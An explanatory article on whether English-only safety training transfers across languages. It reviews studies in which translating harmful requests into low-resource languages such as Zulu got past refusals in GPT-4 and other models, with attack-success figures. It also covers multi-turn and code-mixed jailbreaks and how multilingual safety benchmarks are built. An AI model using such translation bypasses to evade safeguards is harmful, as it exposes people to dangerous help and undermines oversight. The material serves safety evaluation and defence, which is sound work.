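# Cross-lingual transfer of safety behavior trained on English-only labels

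## What English-only safety training is and what transfer would mean

Cross-lingual transfer of safety behavior occurs when a language model that learned to refuse harmful requests in one language also refuses them in languages where it had no such training. Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots and writing tools, to decline requests for help with violence, fraud, weapons and similar harms, mostly using examples in English. When the training examples and preference judgments about harmful requests exist only in English, they are called English-only safety labels. People then use the models in other languages, such as Thai, Hausa or Italian. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, put the number of people who speak languages with little available training text at nearly 1.2 billion. English-only labels protect these people only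 to the extent that refusals transfer to their languages.

### From text predictor to assistant that refuses

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text on pages from the internet. Those pages come in many languages, so the model learns much more than English. At this stage it continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, and it has no consistent way of handling harmful ones.

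In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues turned OpenAI's pretrained model GPT-3 into the assistant InstructGPT in three steps. First, about 40 contractors supplied examples of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) to imitate such examples on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the assistant generated answers to 31,000 prompts while a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

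The same kinds of label can teach refusal. A supervised example pairs a harmful request with a refusal for the model to imitate. A preference label marks a refusal as the better of two answers to a harmful request. For potentially harmful requests, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training rather than teaching refusal, and left the harder design decisions to later work. A year later, teaching refusal was a normal part of training. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as models trained to refuse requests for harmful information.

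*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that achieves the same goal without a reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO uses a frozen copy of the starting model and a list of triples, each containing a request, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. For each triple, it divides each answer's probability under the model being trained by its probability under the frozen copy. It then adjusts the model's weights so that the preferred answer's ratio grows relative to the rejected answer's, which makes the model more inclined towards the preferred kind of answer. Triples that the model still ranks wrongly get the largest adjustments.

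In symbols, training lowers this quantity, averaged over all the triples:

loss = −log σ( β·log[P(w|x) / R(w|x)] − β·log[P(l|x) / R(l|x)] )

Here x is the request, w the preferred answer and l the rejected one. P is the probability under the model being trained, and R is the probability under the frozen copy. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the copy. Nothing in the formula refers to a language. With English-only labels, every x, w and l is in English, so training optimizes the model on English triples and sets no target for its Zulu answers. If the Zulu answers change anyway, it is because the model uses the same weights for every language, and training on the English triples changed them.

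### How English-centred the safety data are

InstructGPT's training data were over 96% English. Later reviews of the research literature suggest that safety work has remained similarly focused on English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020–2024 from the main conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It found a large and growing gap between the amount of work on English and on other languages, with little attention even to languages that have plenty of text. Researchers rarely studied a non-English language on its own, and papers on English often did not document clearly which language they covered.

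In *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) systematically reviewed 43 studies from June 2021 to June 2025. They cite a figure from *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of open datasets for testing and improving model safety, that 78.5% of the datasets it lists are exclusively in English. They also call the belief that safety behavior learned in a well-resourced language will generalize to others "largely untested", and their counts help explain why. About 86% of the studies only benchmarked models, 12% combined benchmarks with fine-tuning, and 2% only fine-tuned models. Benchmarking a finished model can show that it behaves worse in Bengali than in English, but a training experiment is needed to measure how the English labels affected its behavior in Bengali.

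Other reviews, based on different selections of papers, reach similar conclusions. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu) covers 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026, 27 of them about safety, and concludes that they were largely designed for English-dominant settings. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues) draws on a review of 207 studies and describes present safety mechanisms as "English-optimized". *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies selected from about 1,500 records and finds that the prevailing training methods rely mostly on English data.

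These counts of published work show that researchers mostly study and label English, but they don't cover the private safety data used to train commercial models. That data may well include a broader mix of languages, so a commercial model's good behavior in French is weak evidence that English labels alone produced it.

### The basic measurements

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. In their test of GPT-4, Yong, Menghini and Bach had human annotators label each answer "bypass" if the model engaged with the harmful request, "reject" if it refused, or "unclear" if the answer was nonsense or contained neither harmful substance nor a refusal. The ASR is the percentage of answers labeled "bypass", so a low ASR can reflect unclear answers as well as refusals. For requests in Guarani, about two thirds of GPT-4's answers were unclear and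 fewer than a fifth were refusals.

A model could also bring its ASR down to zero by refusing everything. Measuring over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, would reveal this. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that simply adding safety feedback or giving it more weight often makes models "overly safe", so that they refuse more and are less useful. If an experiment reports a falling ASR in a language but not the over-refusal rate in that language, readers can't tell whether the model got better at recognising harm or only became more reluctant to answer.

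The language gap is a model's ASR in a given language minus its ASR in English on the same requests, in percentage points. If a model's ASR is 12% in Thai and 2% in English, its language gap for Thai is 10 points.

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training, though the cutoff is a matter of convention. Krasnodębska and colleagues use a common six-class scheme from Joshi and co-workers. Class 5 languages have extensive labelled and unlabelled data and strong industrial and governmental backing. Class 4 languages have abundant raw text but limited labelled data, and class 0 languages, at the bottom of the scale, have virtually no digital footprint. Of the safety datasets that Krasnodębska and colleagues examined, 89.7% include at least one class 5 language and only 7.7% include one from class 0. Yong, Menghini and Bach used three groups, with Zulu, Scots Gaelic,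 Hmong and Guarani as their low-resource languages. They counted Hindi as high-resource, whereas Lemofouet and colleagues include work on Hindi in a review of low-resource languages. Two papers can therefore disagree about low-resource languages partly because they tested different ones.

### Putting a number on transfer

Transfer is how much safety training in one language reduces harmful answers in another language that has no safety labels. Expressing transfer as a ratio makes it easier to compare languages and experiments. The ratio is the relative reduction in the unlabelled language divided by the relative reduction in English, where a relative reduction is the fall in attack success rate (ASR) as a fraction of the starting ASR.

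Take an invented case, in which researchers measure one model before and after it trains on English-only safety labels.

| | ASR before | ASR after | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 4% | 76 / 80 = 95% |
| Unlabelled language | 60% | 30% | 30 / 60 = 50% |

Transfer is 0.50 / 0.95, or about 0.53, so the proportional drop in harmful answers was a little over half as large in the unlabelled language as in English. A value of 1 would mean that the proportional drops were equal, and 0 would mean that the unlabelled language did not improve. Transfer is negative if English training increases harmful answers in the unlabelled language, and above 1 if the proportional drop is larger there than in English.

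In the same experiment, English safety training halved the harmful answers that speakers of the other language get, but the language gap alone would suggest that it harmed them. The gap was −20 points before training, because the model answered harmfully less often in the other language than in English, and +26 points afterwards. If the ASR in the other language had been 30% all along, the finished model would still show 4% in English and 30% in the other language, with the same 26-point gap, but transfer would be zero. Measuring transfer therefore requires a test before training as well as after, and testing a released chatbot cannot provide the earlier measurement.

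The ratio uses proportions because languages start with different ASRs. In percentage points, the other language fell by 30 and English by 76, which would give a ratio of 0.39, but a language that starts at 60% cannot fall by 76 points. Proportions are unstable, however, when starting rates are low. If a model answers 5 of 100 harmful requests harmfully before training and 4 afterwards, a single answer accounts for the entire 20% relative reduction. The ratio also counts any fall in the ASR as a gain. If English training damaged the model's command of the other language, so that harmful answers turned into nonsense, measured transfer would rise. The ratio is safest to read alongside the rates of unclear answers and over-refusal.

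### Two opposed expectations

There are respectable reasons to expect transfer near 1 and respectable reasons to expect much less. The optimistic argument starts from how a multilingual model handles meaning:

1. The model turns requests with the same meaning into similar internal states, whatever language they come in.
2. English safety labels connect refusal to the internal state that corresponds to harm, and not to the English wording.
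3. A harmful request in another language produces that same internal state.
4. So the model refuses it, without any labels in that language.

Some early support for transfer came from InstructGPT, which sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although such instructions were very rare in its fine-tuning data. Ouyang and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had generalized the notion of following instructions. But their observation was qualitative, and it concerned helpfulness, not refusal. Recent studies of model internals offer more direct support. Among those that Lemofouet and colleagues review, some point to a small set of safety-related neurons common to several languages, and one finds a shared direction in refusal behavior.

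Transfer depends most on the second premise, which English-only labels cannot guarantee. If every harmful request in the training set is in English, a model that refuses harmful requests in any language and one that refuses them only in English have the same DPO loss. Which one training produces depends on what the model had already learned. The third premise is doubtful for languages the model has seen little of. Lemofouet and colleagues note that models often split words into fragments when the script is underrepresented or the language has many word forms, and represent the meaning of those words less well.

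The pessimistic argument is an application of what Wei and colleagues named "mismatched generalization":

1. Pretraining uses a larger and more diverse body of data than safety training does.
2. The model therefore has abilities, among them the command of many languages, that safety training did not cover.
3. Refusal extends less far beyond its training data than those abilities do.
4. So there are languages in which the model can understand and answer a harmful request and does not refuse it.

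Wei and colleagues knew of claims that safety training generalizes across languages, but advised caution about expecting it to generalize far beyond its own data. Yong, Menghini and Bach then applied this idea to natural languages, after GPT-4 answered far more harmful requests in Zulu than in English.

Few people would dispute the first two premises, because published safety data are so centred on English. The third needs more argument than it usually gets. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in other languages from fine-tuning data that were overwhelmingly English. If instruction-following transferred to other languages, anyone who expects refusal not to transfer needs to explain why the two would differ.

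Low transfer to a low-resource language such as Guarani is compatible with both the shared-meaning argument and mismatched generalization. Most of the studies in the review by Lemofouet and colleagues trace weak transfer to uneven pretraining, and one finds that safety training helps mainly in languages with good pretraining coverage. On that account, the model understands the language too poorly to apply what it learned about harm, and more text in the language might help as much as more safety labels. Under mismatched generalization, the model knows the language well enough to answer harmfully, and the obvious remedy is safety labels. The clearest test is therefore a language that the model handles fluently but that its safety data left out. Transfer close to 1 in such a language favours the shared-meaning argument, and transfer well below 1 counts against it.

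## Harmful requests refused in English and answered in translation

A translation bypass is a harmful answer to a translated request that the same model handles safely in English. For example, a chatbot might refuse to help with a fraud when asked in English but help when the same request is in Zulu. In that case, the model's learned refusal did not carry over to Zulu.

If a chatbot helps with a fraud in English as well as in Zulu, its Zulu answer is a sign of weak safety training in general rather than of a bypass through translation. When the model refuses the request only in English, a user with a motive to evade the refusal can do so with a translation tool. A Zulu speaker who asks in her own language may get the same harmful answer without trying to evade anything. The model behaves the same way in both cases, but she gets the weaker protection unintentionally.

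### Counting bypasses

The ASR in a language includes harmful answers to requests that the model also answers harmfully in English. The conditional bypass rate leaves those requests out. It is the number of requests that a model handles safely in English but answers harmfully in translation, divided by the number that it handles safely in English. Here is an invented model's record on 100 harmful requests:

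| | Harmful in translation | Safe in translation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful in English | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Safe in English | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The ASR in translation is 35%, the language gap is 15 points, and the conditional bypass rate is 20/80, or 25%. The 20 bypasses produce a gap of only 15 points because the gap subtracts the five requests that the model answered in English but refused in translation. A model can therefore have many bypasses even if it has no language gap or is less safe in English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found 22 model configurations that were less safe in English.

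The conditional bypass rate can overstate the effect of translation. Language models usually choose each next word partly at random, so a model may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it harmfully on the next. A model that answers any harmful request harmfully 30% of the time, whatever the language, has no language gap. Yet it would give harmful answers in Zulu to 30% of the requests it had refused in English, and it would do the same if asked again in English. Researchers therefore need a second English run for comparison, or settings that remove the randomness, before they can attribute the whole rate to translation.

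### GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known numbers come from Yong and colleagues, who used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public English test set, into 12 languages and sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. To limit randomness, they had the model pick its most probable continuation at every step. They then translated the answers back into English, and human annotators labelled each one as bypass, reject or unclear. Five of the 520 original English requests (0.96%) drew a harmful answer.

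| Group, as the researchers drew it | ASR in each language | Harmful answer in at least one of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Low-resource | Zulu 53.1%, Scots Gaelic 43.1%, Hmong 28.9%, Guarani 16.0% | 79.0% |
| Mid-resource | Bengali 13.3%, Thai 10.4%, Hebrew 7.1%, Ukrainian 2.3% | 21.9% |
| High-resource | Hindi 6.5%, Arabic 3.7%, Mandarin 2.7%, Italian 0.6% | 11.0% |

GPT-4 refused nearly all the harmful requests in English, so counting only those it refused would hardly change these figures. For Zulu, the bypass rate among those requests must be between 52.6% and 53.6%.

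The figure people usually quote, 79%, is the success rate for an attacker who can try a request in all four low-resource languages (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani) and needs only one attempt to work. It is higher than the rate in any single language. If the attempts were independent, the rates for the four languages would combine to 84%. The measured figure is a little lower, which suggests that the same requests tended to succeed in more than one language.

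The average bypass rate across the four languages is 35%, which is closer to what a speaker of one of them would encounter, although the rates range widely from Guarani to Zulu. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes translation into low-resource languages as raising the bypass rate from under 1% to 79%, but this compares four attempts at each translated request with one at each English request.

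Many of the harmful answers were coherent and on topic when translated back, so GPT-4 was proficient enough in these languages to give harmful answers in them, as mismatched generalization predicts. Yong and colleagues also compared translation with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. The most successful English jailbreak they tried worked on 55.8% of the requests, not much more often than translation into Zulu alone. However, the jailbreak produced more detailed harmful answers than translation into low-resource languages did, and the ASR doesn't measure how detailed a harmful answer is.

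About two thirds of the answers in Hmong and in Guarani were unclear, so the low rates for both are hard to interpret. GPT-4 often identified the language or translated the request into English without answering it. Yong and colleagues did not analyse whether poor translation of the requests or GPT-4's weakness in the language caused this. They studied one version of one model, whose training data OpenAI had not published, and presented the work as preliminary. They shared the results with OpenAI before publication, so it may well have trained later models specifically to refuse translated harmful requests.

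### With and without a wish to evade

In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested accidental and deliberate bypassing of safeguards separately. Their test set, MultiJail, contains 315 harmful English requests translated into nine other languages. In the "unintentional" scenario, the model receives only the translated request, as it would from someone who simply writes in that language. In the "intentional" scenario, the researchers add a malicious English instruction to the request to imitate a user trying to defeat the safeguards.

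In the unintentional scenario, prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to produce harmful output as prompts in high-resource ones. In the intentional scenario, the rate of harmful answers reached 80.92% for ChatGPT and 40.71% for GPT-4. Because the intentional scenario combined a change of language with a hostile instruction, those two percentages are poor evidence about the effect of translation alone.

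In the unintentional scenario, the average rate of harmful answers was similar with human translations (10.19%) and machine translations (11.15%), which suggests that clumsy machine output was not the main cause of the failures. Writing well in her own language may therefore do little to protect a user, and *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* also concludes that a user asking in her own language can get less protection than one asking in English. The scenario still leaves out much of ordinary use, because researchers wrote the requests in English to be harmful, and few speakers of Bengali or Javanese would ask for the same things in the same way.

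### Whether plain translation still works

By 2026, some researchers thought developers had largely fixed this vulnerability. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, call single requests in translation "mostly ineffective". They tested seven commercial models: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-3-mini. They took requests from MultiJail and used Google Translate to put them into Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. To check the translations, they translated them back into English and kept only the 47 requests that scored well above average on all three measures of similarity to the originals. They read and labelled the models' answers themselves.

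Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the requests in any language, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. Language significantly affected whether answers were harmful, harmless or unrelated to the request. When the researchers merged the harmless and unrelated answers, its effect on harm was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.089).

That result supports "ineffective" less strongly than it appears to, because a test of 47 requests can easily miss a real difference. DeepSeek's 17.4% amounts to about eight answers, and a model with a true rate of 5% would give two or three on average. English also had the lowest rate for all seven models, as we would expect if language had a modest but real effect.

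Marx and Dunaiski support their claim of progress with a comparison to 2023, when they say Deng and colleagues found a harmful response rate of 83.49% in Kiswahili for GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. This figure very probably comes from the intentional scenario, which adds a malicious instruction, because it is close to the 80.92% that Deng and colleagues report for ChatGPT in that scenario and far from the 10.19% average for translation alone. Rates for plain translation on MultiJail were therefore already fairly low in 2023, and most of the apparent fall comes from comparing two different tests.

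*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) reports a small test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight Meta model that anyone can download and run. Gaikwad took 100 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and translated them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog with NLLB, Meta's open translation model. A judge model then labeled the answers safe or unsafe. Gaikwad dropped the 25 requests about copyright because they measured ability rather than safety, since the model could reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones.

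On the remaining 75 requests, the model gave no unsafe answers in English, but it gave 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%) across the other five languages. The rate ranged from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. Because the model gave no unsafe answers in English, the conditional bypass rate, the attack success rate and the language gap are equal. Most of the unsafe answers were to HarmBench's contextual requests, which include a passage of background text. The model answered these unsafely in 24 of 125 attempts, compared with 11 of 250 for the standard requests.

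Gaikwad reports a probability of 0.0013 that a difference this large would arise by chance if the rates were equal. His calculation treats the 375 answers as independent, but they answer the same 75 requests in five languages, and the 35 unsafe ones could come from as few as ten different requests. The real uncertainty is therefore larger. He does acknowledge that the highest rate for Yoruba, 24% on the contextual requests, rests on six answers that no Yoruba speaker checked.

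Gaikwad also takes the gap between his 9.3% and the 79% reported by Yong and colleagues as consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training, but the 79% counts success in any of four languages, while his figure averages single attempts. The studies share two languages, Hindi and Bengali, which allow a fairer comparison. In Hindi, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 6.5% of requests in 2023, and Llama-3.1-8B did so for 9.3% in Gaikwad's test. In Bengali, the rates were 13.3% and 10.7%, respectively. The models, requests and graders all differ, so these results don't rule out improvement, but they give no sign of a large fall in harmful answers.

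### The 79-language study

The largest of these tests suggests the opposite of Marx and Dunaiski's results. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, evaluated ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Among requests that a model handled safely in English, the mean bypass rate ranged from 21.9% to 44.4% across models. The bypasses were concentrated in certain language families, which were broadly the same across models.

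Migone's employer has a commercial interest in this result. He is vice president of research and innovation at Welo Data, according to a company press release (Welo Data, 2026). Welo Data, a division of the translation firm Welocalize, sells multilingual data for training AI systems. It had already published a white paper with the same main title, also on ten models and 79 languages, and a company release lists David Harper, one of its data scientists, as lead author (Welo Data, 2025). Migone's paper looks like a later analysis of the same study. *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), the company's article about the findings, recommends training on data created by native speakers and offers to evaluate the reader's model. This interest does not make the numbers wrong, but it is a good reason to want an independent team to repeat the test.

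Welo Data's marketing article called language family a strong predictor of unsafe answers, and put the odds of one 60–90% higher in Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. In the paper, Migone concedes that this ordering of families is confounded with translation degeneracy (translations that have broken down). A family could rank as dangerous because safety training fails there, or because the translation software does. He makes the narrower claim that models differ in how they order the families, and that these differences remain under every control he applied.

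The company says the requests behind the 21.9–44.4% range came from AdvBench, MultiJail, HarmBench and two other public sets, and included controversial and safe prompts as well as harmful ones. On a controversial question, a model may discuss the topic carefully in English and carelessly in translation, which is a milder failure than helping with a weapon. Commercial software did the translation, with human checks on samples, and an automated grader labelled more than 210,000 answers, or about 266 for each model in each language.

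### Comparing the three results

| Study | Models | Languages besides English | Requests | Grading | Harmful answers outside English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marx and Dunaiski | 7 commercial | 4 African | 47, filtered for translation quality | Human | Above 10% only for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Gaikwad | Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 75 | Judge model | 9.3% of all requests |
| Migone | 10 | 78 low-resource | About 266 in the company's account | Automated, in the company's account | 21.9–44.4% of requests handled safely in English |

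Much of the disagreement could come from the choice of models. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) tests safety in four languages, including English, and a score of 1 means perfectly safe. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 both in English and over all four languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 over all four, which count equally, so it averaged about 0.49 in the other three. *LSR* (2026), a test in West African languages, found that the same Gemini model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35–55% in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. Some of the responses that weren't refusals may have been confused or off the point rather than harmful. Still, the drop is large, and the model is newer than the two Geminis in Marx and Dunaiski's sample, so it is hard to say that developers in general have solved the problem.

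An average over several models can hide this. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined ten models that could either call an outside tool, such as a search, or answer directly. Across seven languages, 2.0% of the direct answers to harmful requests were harmful. The rate was zero for Qwen-3.5-27B but 24.5%, within Migone's range, for Gemma-4-31B in Igbo. The 2.0% also excludes requests for which a model called a tool, and all of the harm observed from Qwen came after a tool call.

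Translation quality is harder to weigh because it can push the results in either direction. A garbled request may get a nonsense answer, which lowers the rate of harmful responses. It may also hide the harm from the model but keep enough meaning for the model to produce an answer that a grader marks as unsafe. Marx and Dunaiski tried to remove the garbled cases, but sentences that keep their meaning when translated into isiZulu and back are probably simpler than average, and their harm may be easier to recognise, so the filter could have selected the requests that models refuse most easily. Migone's much wider set of languages includes some that translation software handles badly, and the problems he reports with translation degeneracy show that this affects the results.

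The graders also differ in how they handle confused answers. Marx and Dunaiski had a separate category for nonsense and unrelated answers, while the grader in Welo Data's account had only two labels, safe and unsafe, so every confused answer had to count as one or the other. Welo Data reports high agreement between its grader and human experts, but other evidence gives less reason to trust graders in low-resource languages. *TukaBench* (2026), a test in African languages, compared a judge model's labels with reference labels and found average agreement of 79.8 out of 100 in Swahili but only 57.0 in Amharic. With errors that large, a reported rate of 20% or 40% could be much too high or much too low. Low rates need the same caution, since some models appear safe in a language mainly because they don't understand it, as *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026)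 found for Yoruba.

The choice of denominator matters most for models that are often unsafe in English. In Gaikwad's test, counting only the prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered safely in English doesn't change its result. But Welo Data describes a group of models with consistently high rates of unsafe answers in every language and a gap of less than 6 points. Such a model could have a high conditional bypass rate merely because its answers vary from one attempt to the next.

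The three results do not strictly contradict each other. Translation alone still gets harmful answers from some models in some languages, and the strongest recent models show little or no loss in the few languages where *AIR-BENCH Live* tested them. Migone's range depends too much on the choice of grader and the quality of translation to serve as an estimate for models in general. Plain translation is also the simplest case. Marx and Dunaiski report that spreading a request over several turns remains effective, though this often works in English too, and *Minionese* reports that prompts that mix languages also remain effective.

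### Why the rankings change

Migone also found that the models' ranking by conditional rate depends on how the rate is calculated. He used the same answers to condition on English safety in three ways, all meant to estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank across the three.

In a hypothetical case, two models receive the same 100 harmful requests in English. Model A handles 60 safely, and Model B handles 95 safely, including all of A's 60. In translation, A gives harmful answers to 15 of its 60 (25%) and B to 30 of its 95 (32%), so A looks safer. But if only 12 of B's 30 harmful answers are to the 60 requests that both models handle safely in English, B's rate on those shared requests is 20%, compared with 25% for A, and B looks safer.

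Model A had the lower conditional bypass rate in the first comparison partly because the rate excludes requests that a model already answered harmfully in English. Of the 100 requests, A answered 40 harmfully in English and B answered five. A's 40 were probably the hardest to refuse, and B refused most of them in English, so they counted towards B's rate and gave it more chances to fail in translation. Choosing the model with the lower conditional rate would mean choosing the one that is far more dangerous in English, which is a good reason to publish the plain ASR in both languages next to the conditional rate.

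## How multilingual safety tests are built

The studies of translated requests disagreed partly because they translated the requests and graded the answers differently. Building a multilingual safety test involves other stages too, and a mistake at any stage can look like a difference between languages. The builders first choose which harms to cover and find or write the requests. Then they translate the requests, check that the meaning survived, collect a model's answers and decide which ones are harmful. Many also include harmless requests to measure over-refusal.

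### Choosing the harms

Most lists of harms come from Western policy settings, and according to Mustafa and Wu's review of 37 benchmarks, builders usually apply them elsewhere with little change. These lists can miss harms that matter locally. IndoSafety, an Indonesian test, has seven categories specific to Indonesia, including regional separatism and misreadings of Pancasila, the state philosophy. Two widely used lists contain none of the seven. A category of sensitive topics was dropped from SafetyBench, a test in Chinese and English, because answers in the two languages diverged systematically on politics.

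In *LinguaSafe*, Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) sorted material in 12 languages into five broad domains and 23 subtypes, and consulted local laws and customs to fill them. Mustafa and Wu still consider this list of categories Western-derived.

The choice of harmful requests also affects the attack success rate. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built a test set, MSafeTemp, from 200 HarmBench requests. They left out HarmBench's contextual requests because their harm depends on accompanying text. In Gaikwad's test, Llama-3.1-8B answered contextual requests unsafely more than four times as often as standard ones, so it would probably look safer on MSafeTemp.

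### Translated, localized and natively written requests

A translated request keeps the scenario of the English original, including its people and places. A localized request also adapts the scenario to the target culture. CultureGuard, for example, replaced the American Social Security number with Aadhaar, India's national identity number. Natively written requests are originally in the target language. Test builders recruit speakers to write them or draw them from text that speakers have already published.

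| Kind of request | What it can measure | What it cannot measure |
|---|---|---|
| Translated | The language gap, because the same request exists in English | Harms with no English counterpart, and everyday wording |
| Localized | Whether refusals extend to local groups, places and institutions | The effect of language alone, if the setting changes with it |
| Natively written | Harms and phrasing that come from speakers themselves | The language gap, unless someone also translates the requests into English |

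Having the same requests in both languages is less necessary for measuring transfer than for measuring the language gap. Transfer depends on how far the ASR in a language falls during training, and natively written Bengali requests can be used to measure that fall without an English version. The transfer ratio would then be less exact because it would compare reductions on different requests, but the test would cover harms that translated requests miss.

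The way a test's prompts are written seems to affect how safe a model looks. IndoSafety found that models which looked safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers substantially more often in colloquial Indonesian and in Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Ning and colleagues cite earlier research in which naturally occurring text drew more toxic output from models than translations did. ChatGPT had an attack success rate of 53% on FLAMES, a Chinese test that draws on values such as harmony and benevolence, but only 1.6% and 3.1% on two other Chinese tests. Culture may account for only part of this larger difference, because the prompts in FLAMES are also more adversarial.

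Native material has its own biases. AraSafe contains 12,000 prompts collected from 110 Arabic speakers in eight countries, but about two thirds of the speakers were from Egypt. Ning and colleagues took much of their native text from online forums and social media, and used two classifiers to pick out the harmful parts. If those classifiers detect harm less reliably in Hungarian than in English, the Hungarian material will lack the harms they missed. A chatbot may well miss the same harms, in which case the test would leave out some of the requests that are most important to include.

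### Changing the language and the setting separately

When a localized request gets a different answer from its English original, the cause could be either the language or the setting. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. The test, a joint project of the company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, covers national security and public safety. It has 670 requests that mention particular institutions, places or events, each in four versions: English or Korean, with an American or a Korean setting. Another 565 requests have no local references and exist in both languages.

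They score each version from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more harmful answers. Suppose a model gets these scores:

| | American setting | Korean setting |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30 | 26 |
| Korean | 20 | 22 |

A test with only the English original and the fully localized version would show a drop of 8 points, from 30 to 22. That drop combines a 10-point drop from the change of language with a 2-point rise from the change of setting. Lee and colleagues define the effect of setting as the average drop across the two languages, here (4 − 2) / 2, or 1 point. The average is close to zero because changing the setting lowered the score by 4 points in one language and raised it by 2 in the other, so the four separate scores are more informative.

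The Korean versions consistently drew less harmful answers, although the researchers had expected Korean settings to get past safeguards built around American ones. In some models, the Korean setting partly offset this reduction in harm. Part of the reduction came from the elaborate wording of the requests. When the researchers removed the jailbreak tactics and asked directly, the Korean versions drew only slightly less harmful answers from closed models and more harmful answers from open ones. By contrast, in CAGE, another Korean test, localized requests succeeded more often than translated ones. CAGE uses model-written prompts and covers a broader range of harms, so neither result settles how localization affects safety in general.

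### Checking that the meaning survived

Harmful requests are hard to translate because many language models refuse to do it. SafetyBench reports that ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe content and altered other passages, so it switched to Baidu's translation service. A softened translation makes a model look safer than it is, and the test results don't show that the translation is the cause.

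For LinguaSafe, Google Translate or a language model produced the first translations. A model then assessed whether they suited a safety test, for example by preserving the harmful intent and fitting the local context. The weaker translations were then refined, and human annotators reviewed and corrected the output. In a check of 500 sampled entries, plain translation by a language model had an error rate of 71% in Bengali and 36% in Malay. The full process reduced these to 12% and 3%. Not every error changes what a request asks for, but the remaining error rate was still four times as high in Bengali as in Malay, which could account for some of any difference between their safety scores.

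For ROK-FORTRESS, native Korean speakers translated the requests without AI tools, replaced the American references and then translated the result back into English as a check. Back-translation can reveal lost or altered meaning, but it is less likely to reveal awkward wording, because a translator can often understand a clumsy sentence and translate it into natural English.

### MSafeTemp, step by step

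Neuwinger and colleagues avoid most of the refusals by removing the harmful terms before translation. The pipeline uses Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight Google model, to write the material and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to check it.

1. Gemma finds the shortest phrases that make an English request harmful and replaces each with a typed slot, a label such as "illicit substance" or "protected group". The result is a template.
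2. GPT-OSS checks that the template makes sense by itself, has clear slots and remains faithful to the original. If it fails, Gemma gets up to two more attempts.
3. Gemma translates the text around the slots. GPT-OSS checks the meaning, the language and the position of the slots, and Gemma repairs only the passages it flags. After at most three rounds of repair, the pipeline keeps the best version.
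4. Gemma writes two paraphrases of the translated template, which makes three templates for each request and language.
5. Gemma fills each template with five sets of harmful terms in the target language, for up to 15 harmful variants. In separate branches, it fills the slots with harmless terms or with local ones.
6. GPT-OSS checks each harmful variant for harmfulness, language quality, coherence and preservation of the original framing. It applies the same final check to localized variants.

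The local terms come from a "cultural card", a list of groups, organisations, events and institutions with notes on how people speak about them. Gemma wrote the cards and Google's Gemini Flash 3.6 corrected them. The researchers reviewed cards by hand only for a few languages they knew. The part of the collection built for training has between 19 and 68 local terms per language. GPT-OSS classified only about 28% of the templates as suitable for a local term, because the term has to match the slot, make historical sense and not swap victim and perpetrator. Gemma may also rephrase the sentence around a local term, so the localized and generic versions can differ in more than that term.

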